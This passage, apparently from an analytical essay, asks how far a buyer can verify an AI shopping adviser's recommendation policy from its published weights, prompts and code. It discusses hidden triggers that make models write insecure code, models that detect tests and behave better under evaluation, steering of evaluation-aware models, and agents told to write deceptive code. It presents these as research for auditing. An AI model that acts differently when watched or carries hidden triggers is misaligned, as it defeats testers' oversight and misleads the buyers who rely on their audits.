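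Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, has since reported a similar claim about Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, that it was 19 percent more likely to write hackable code for a US defence contractor. An effect that small is hard to check. If Qwen3-Coder started from R1's baseline of 19 percent, the rate would rise to 22.6 percent, and a tester would need about 2,000 answers per group to detect the difference reliably. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, finds that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

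The R1 case also shows that the formula for rare inputs is optimistic, because it assumes that one bad answer is enough to reveal the behaviour. One insecure program can't reveal a trigger when 19 percent of programs are insecure without one, so the tester needs hundreds of answers for every trigger she suspects. That is manageable for 121 candidates, but 10,000 would take about 4 million answers. CrowdStrike knew where to look, and concedes that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. The company also doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that the effect is a by-product of training it to follow Chinese content rules. If so, DeepSeek published a policy without knowing what it was. Bayesian persuasion leaves out this case because it assumes that the sender chooses π.

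### Models that recognise a test

A tester faces a worse problem if the model can tell her questions from a customer's. Suppose the adviser recommends 20 percent of bad products when it detects a test and 60 percent otherwise, and it detects nine tests in ten. The tester measures q as 0.24 and approves the adviser. For buyers, q is 0.6, and a recommended product is good 42 percent of the time. More tests of the same kind would make the tester more confident in the wrong figure.

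Language models can often tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of transcripts from both. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline. This ability is all a developer would need to train a model that behaves differently when tested, though a model that has the ability doesn't necessarily act on it.

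Running the downloaded weights removes some of the clues that could reveal a test. A website can identify testers by their accounts or by how many questions they ask, and it can do this outside the model, where studying the model would not reveal it. A downloaded model can detect a test only from its input. If the tester gives it the exact text of a real customer's session, under the same settings, it must assign the same probabilities to every reply as it would for the customer. The best test inputs are therefore recorded sessions, which a company that buys through the adviser could supply from its own logs.

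Testing is harder for an adviser that browses shops and compares prices by itself, because the tester has to imitate every page it might visit. CAISI ran its hijacking tests in a simulated workspace with synthetic emails, calendars and documents. A model could learn to distinguish such a workspace from a real one.

A tester who has the weights can also interfere with the model's recognition that it is being tested, which nobody can do through a website. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues trained an open-weight model to add a harmless habit, writing type annotations in Python code, mainly when it believed it was under evaluation. Using the model from before this training, they found a direction in its internal activity that separated evaluation from real use. Pushing the trained model's activity along that direction made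 it behave as if in real use, even when the prompt contained an obvious sign of a test.

The experiment was easier than a real audit because the researchers had planted the habit and knew what a successful result would look like. They also had the model from before the extra training, which a seller might not release. Moreover, a model with altered activity is not quite the one buyers use. If its q rises from 0.24 to 0.6 after the alteration, the tester has good reason to distrust the first figure, but she can't just adopt the second, because the alteration may have changed more than the model's belief about being tested.

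## What published prompts and program code add to published weights

A tester has to give the released adviser a system prompt to run it, and the seller's website runs the model inside software that the weights file doesn't contain. The seller could publish both the prompt and the software. How much a buyer learns from reading them depends on what else determines the adviser's message.

| Published object | Example | What still decides the message |
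|---|---|---|
| A prompt | "Recommend 43 percent of bad products" | The weights and decoding settings |
| Code around a model | A program that sorts products by a model's scores | The scores |
| Code that computes the message | A program that applies a rule to a return rate | The return rate and any random draw |

### A percentage in a prompt

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt as the sender's strategy. Both sender and receiver are language models, and the method searches for better strategies by rewriting their prompts, which are far shorter than their parameters. This suggests that the seller could easily publish a policy by posting the prompt "Recommend every good product and 43 percent of bad ones."

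The instruction in the prompt is only an input to the policy, and the weights determine its effect. If each customer starts a fresh conversation, the model can't count how many bad products it has already recommended. To follow the instruction by randomizing alone, it would have to give "Buy" a probability of 0.43 for every bad product.

Language models are poor at randomizing their answers with requested probabilities. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with 45 percent probability and "0" otherwise, and it answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls. The share of 1s stayed near zero for requests below 50 percent and jumped to nearly 100 percent above that. Raising the temperature to its maximum had almost no effect, and seven other models showed the same jump.

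An adviser like this would have a q of about 0.02, and sales would be 0.31 instead of 0.6. A recommended product would be good 96 percent of the time, so a buyer who believed the prompt would underestimate how often recommended products are good.

The error can also hurt the buyer. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models on nine stated probabilities. When one of them, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, answered without reasoning first, it picked an option in 56 percent of replies after being told to pick it 1 percent of the time. If an adviser recommended bad products at that rate, the posterior probability that a recommended product was good would be 0.43, and a buyer who trusted the "1 percent" would lose money. When Nemotron reasoned before answering, it nearly always chose the more likely option, as did the other five models. The same instruction can therefore produce very different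 policies, depending on the model and its settings.

A model can describe a distribution correctly without following it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose between two options with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent. It chose the first in all 200 calls, but described the distribution correctly when asked. An adviser might likewise quote the seller's 43 percent to any buyer who asks, while following another policy.

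Jang and colleagues also explain why raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. For some requests, the top answer's score was 14 higher than the next. At temperature T, the odds between those answers are e^(14/T), so odds of 7 to 3 need a temperature of 14/ln(7/3), or about 17, but the service allows at most 2. The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant seems to make the mismatch worse. In OLMo-2, an open model with checkpoints from every stage, the average distance from the requested distribution rose from 0.24 to 0.44 over three rounds of such training, where 0 is a perfect match.

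These failures matter when someone can exploit them. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability. An attacker who knew Gemini 3.1 Pro's actual frequencies and struck the server the model inspected least would have succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if the choices had been equally likely.

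None of these experiments involved product advice, and a real adviser's q would also depend on the listings. Even so, the number in the prompt would be a poor guide to q.

### Giving the model a source of randomness

One possible remedy is to show the model its earlier choices. When Foster did this, some models filled quotas instead of choosing independently. Gemma 4, asked to pick an option a third of the time, picked it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences. Independent draws would have produced about 12 such sequences.

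A quota produces the right average but makes the next choice predictable. Suppose the adviser recommends exactly three of every seven bad products. Someone who knows it has already recommended three can be sure that the next recommendation in that group is for a good product. Someone who knows it has rejected four and recommended none can be sure that it will recommend the next bad product, and so learns nothing from a recommendation.

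Another remedy, proposed in *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025), is to have the model write a random string and calculate its choice from the characters. For example, it could add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by seven, and recommend a bad product if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. The method brought several models much closer to the requested probabilities, but it works only if the strings vary enough. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with the same characters, which biased the results.

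A random number generator outside the model works better. When Foster's models could call one, their average error on stated probabilities fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less, about as much as chance alone would produce. But the models didn't have to use it. In a game where the best strategy was to randomize, Gemma 4 called the generator in 98 percent of decisions when the two players' prizes were balanced, but in 7 percent when one of either player's prizes was larger. A seller who wants q to be 3/7 would do better to make the draw in code that the model can't skip.

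### Grok's published prompts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publishes prompts for its Grok assistant and for the Grok account that answers posts on the social network X. It started in May 2025, after an unauthorized change to the account's prompt. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports that the change had bypassed xAI's review process.

Two months later, over the July 4 weekend, xAI added an instruction to Grok's published prompts not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The Decoder's *Grok praised Hitler and spread anti-Semitic memes following a recent update* reports that the rest of the line limited this to "well substantiated" claims. On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line that night.

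Anyone following the published prompts could have expected more provocative answers. But the line gave little reason to expect praise for Hitler, because it covered only well-substantiated claims. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that the line also appeared in a prompt that xAI published for Grok 4 after the episode. The wording alone was therefore a weak basis for predicting what happened.

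xAI later blamed different instructions. Its statement, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), attributed the posts to an update in code upstream of the bot, "independent of the underlying language model". The update had brought back "deprecated instructions", which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible, and Willison (2025) reproduces three of them. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another asked it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which gave anyone who wrote to Grok some control over its policy.

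Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the first of these lines had never appeared in the published prompts, and that xAI was still updating the public collection by hand. Someone who had read every published version would have missed an instruction that xAI held responsible. The published policy was incomplete and did not bind the account. The company's explanation is also hard to verify, because outsiders had no copy of the model on which to repeat xAI's experiments.

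xAI promised to publish the new prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that the revised version told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values". A reader can't find out what those are from the prompt, since they depend on the weights.

Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude models and a log of changes to them, but not the models' weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies, notes that the published updates don't apply when other companies use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, and that the prompts omit descriptions of the tools available to the model. If a shopping adviser's published prompt had the same omission, readers could miss that the adviser can look up the seller's profit margins.

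In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded that DeepSeek had made its weights public but did not disclose a system prompt for its own hosted service. A tester needs both the weights and the prompt.

### Code around a model

Code gives a reader more certainty than a prompt because a computer carries out each instruction exactly. The code may still leave the important decision to a model, as X's feed does. When the company, then called Twitter, published much of its recommendation code in 2023, the main ranking step worked as follows. A neural network predicted how likely a reader was to like a post, reply to it, report it, and so on. The program then calculated

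score = Σ w(a) × P(a), where the sum runs over all actions a.

P(a) is the network's prediction for an action and w(a) is a coefficient chosen by the company. The 2023 release listed coefficients of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report, so an expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. But the release didn't include the trained network, so outsiders couldn't work out which posts would get a high score.

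In January 2026 X released code for a newer system, in which a transformer based on xAI's Grok-1 makes the predictions. The release kept the weighted sum but left out both the coefficient values and the trained network that ranks posts on X. A reader could learn which actions count and how the program combines them, but couldn't reproduce the ranking.

The missing coefficients can reverse the ranking of two posts even if the network's predictions are known. Suppose the network gives one post a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, and gives another post a 2 percent chance of each. With the 2023 coefficients, the second post ranks higher, with a score of 0.28 to the first post's 0.185. If the same published formula uses a coefficient of 1 for both likes and replies, the first ranks higher, 0.11 to 0.04.

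For a shopping adviser, such code could still rule out some recommendations. If the program removes every product with a return rate above 20 percent before the model sees the list, the model can't recommend one from that list, whatever its prompt or weights. This gives a buyer the kind of guarantee that verification tools can't yet provide for large language models, as long as the website runs the code and the return rates are accurate.

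### Policies written as source code

If a model's weights are so hard to read, the seller could express the policy in some other form. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recommend this for AI agents that need to respond to each other's strategies. They argue that neural parameters are opaque to other agents.

The first is that an agent that takes another's parameters as input needs a network large enough to process them. If the other agent must also read the first agent's parameters, its network has to grow too, and so on. The second is that different parameters can produce the same behaviour. In the two-unit network discussed earlier, swapping h₁ and h₂ changes the order of the numbers in the file but none of the answers. A layer with ten units has about 3.6 million such orderings, and an agent reading the parameters would have to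 recognise them all as the same policy.

Lin and colleagues therefore have agents express their policies as ordinary programs, which a language model can read. Their method has four steps:

1. Hold one agent's program fixed and show its source code to a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini.
2. Have the model write a program for the other agent that responds to it as well as possible.
3. Run the new program, and use any errors and the resulting payoffs to improve the instructions to the model. Repeat this several times.
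4. Swap the agents' roles and start again. At the end, keep the pair of programs with the highest combined payoff.

In three small games where both agents received the same payoff, the programs quickly found the best outcome. Results were unstable in a harder game, where two agents had to move around a grid and collect food together. Average performance fell in the later stages, and Lin and colleagues kept the programs from the 16th step because those programs had done best.

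These games show that a language model can use another agent's code to coordinate with it. Neither agent had anything to gain by misleading the other, so the games don't show whether a model could detect code written to mislead. Lin and colleagues call language models "approximate interpreters", so a model's reading of code doesn't prove what the code does.

To measure how accurate such readings are, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the source code of 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers replaced the programs' revealing names, and 84 percent when they scrambled all the identifiers. Many of the strategies are well known, so familiarity from training may have helped. Models were less accurate on programs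 that use random draws, which is a drawback for reading a randomized policy like q = 3/7.

In their games between model-written programs, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some of the agents, all based on Kimi K2, to deceive where it helped. According to another language model that judged the programs, only these agents often wrote code designed mainly to mislead. They didn't earn much more than their opponents, but their programs show that readable source code can still be deceptive. The agents' programs inspected their opponents' code less after the first round, as the agents came to rely on the record of previous play.

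### The adviser in ten lines

A very short program leaves less room for misreading. This version of the shopping adviser treats a product as bad if customers return more than 10 percent of the units sold:

```python
import secrets
RETURN_LIMIT = 0.10
def advise(return_rate):
    is_good = return_rate <= RETURN_LIMIT
    if is_good:
        return "Buy"
    draw = secrets.randbelow(7)
    if draw < 3:
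        return "Buy"
    return "Skip"
```

The function `secrets.randbelow(7)` returns a whole number from 0 to 6, each with equal probability. Three of the seven numbers lead to "Buy", so q is exactly 3/7 if the 10 percent limit correctly separates good products from bad ones. A buyer can establish this by reading the program, without running any tests. She could also ask the seller for a formal proof and check it in Lean, the language that Duclaux and colleagues used.

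The program still doesn't bind the website, where the seller could repeat the draw until it gets "Buy". Taking the number from a public source would let buyers check it, but a buyer who sees the number before she decides can undo the policy. If the number is 0, 1 or 2, the adviser says "Buy" about everything, so she ignores it. If it is 3 or more, the adviser recommends only good products, so she follows it. Sales are then 0.3 × 4/7, or about 0.17, which is less than a fully honest adviser would achieve. The seller would have to keep the draw secret until she decides, then prove that it was genuine.

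### A neural network inside the program

The obvious weakness is the line that decides whether a product is good. Return rates are a crude measure of quality, so a seller would probably want a neural network to judge the whole listing instead. The program would be just as short and the draw just as easy to read, but the most important decision would depend on the network's weights.

Let f be the share of bad products that the network calls good, and d the share of the remaining bad products that the draw recommends. If the network recognises all the good products, then

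q = f + (1 − f)d.

With d = 3/7 and f = 0.1, q is 0.49 and the posterior after a recommendation is 0.47, so the buyer shouldn't follow it. If the network calls everything good, q is 1 and the draw never happens. A seller could produce that result by training the network to approve products with high profit margins, without changing the readable code.

The seller can allow for mistakes by lowering d to 1 − 4/(7(1 − f)). This is the formula for the released q under partial commitment, with 1 − f in place of the binding probability ρ. A network that wrongly approves a tenth of bad products therefore reduces d by as much as a website that ignores its announced policy a tenth of the time reduces q. Once f exceeds 3/7, no draw can make the recommendations worth following.

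Separating the draw from the network makes testing easier. Suppose d is 2/7 and f is 0.1, so that q is 0.36. An auditor who saw only the final recommendations would need about 120 bad products to give the adviser a 95 percent chance of passing at a limit of 3/7. If she has the code and the network's weights, she knows d and can check the network's verdicts directly, so she needs to establish only that f is at most 0.2. That takes about 25 products for the same chance of passing. Neither test would be likely to catch a rare trigger phrase like the one described earlier.
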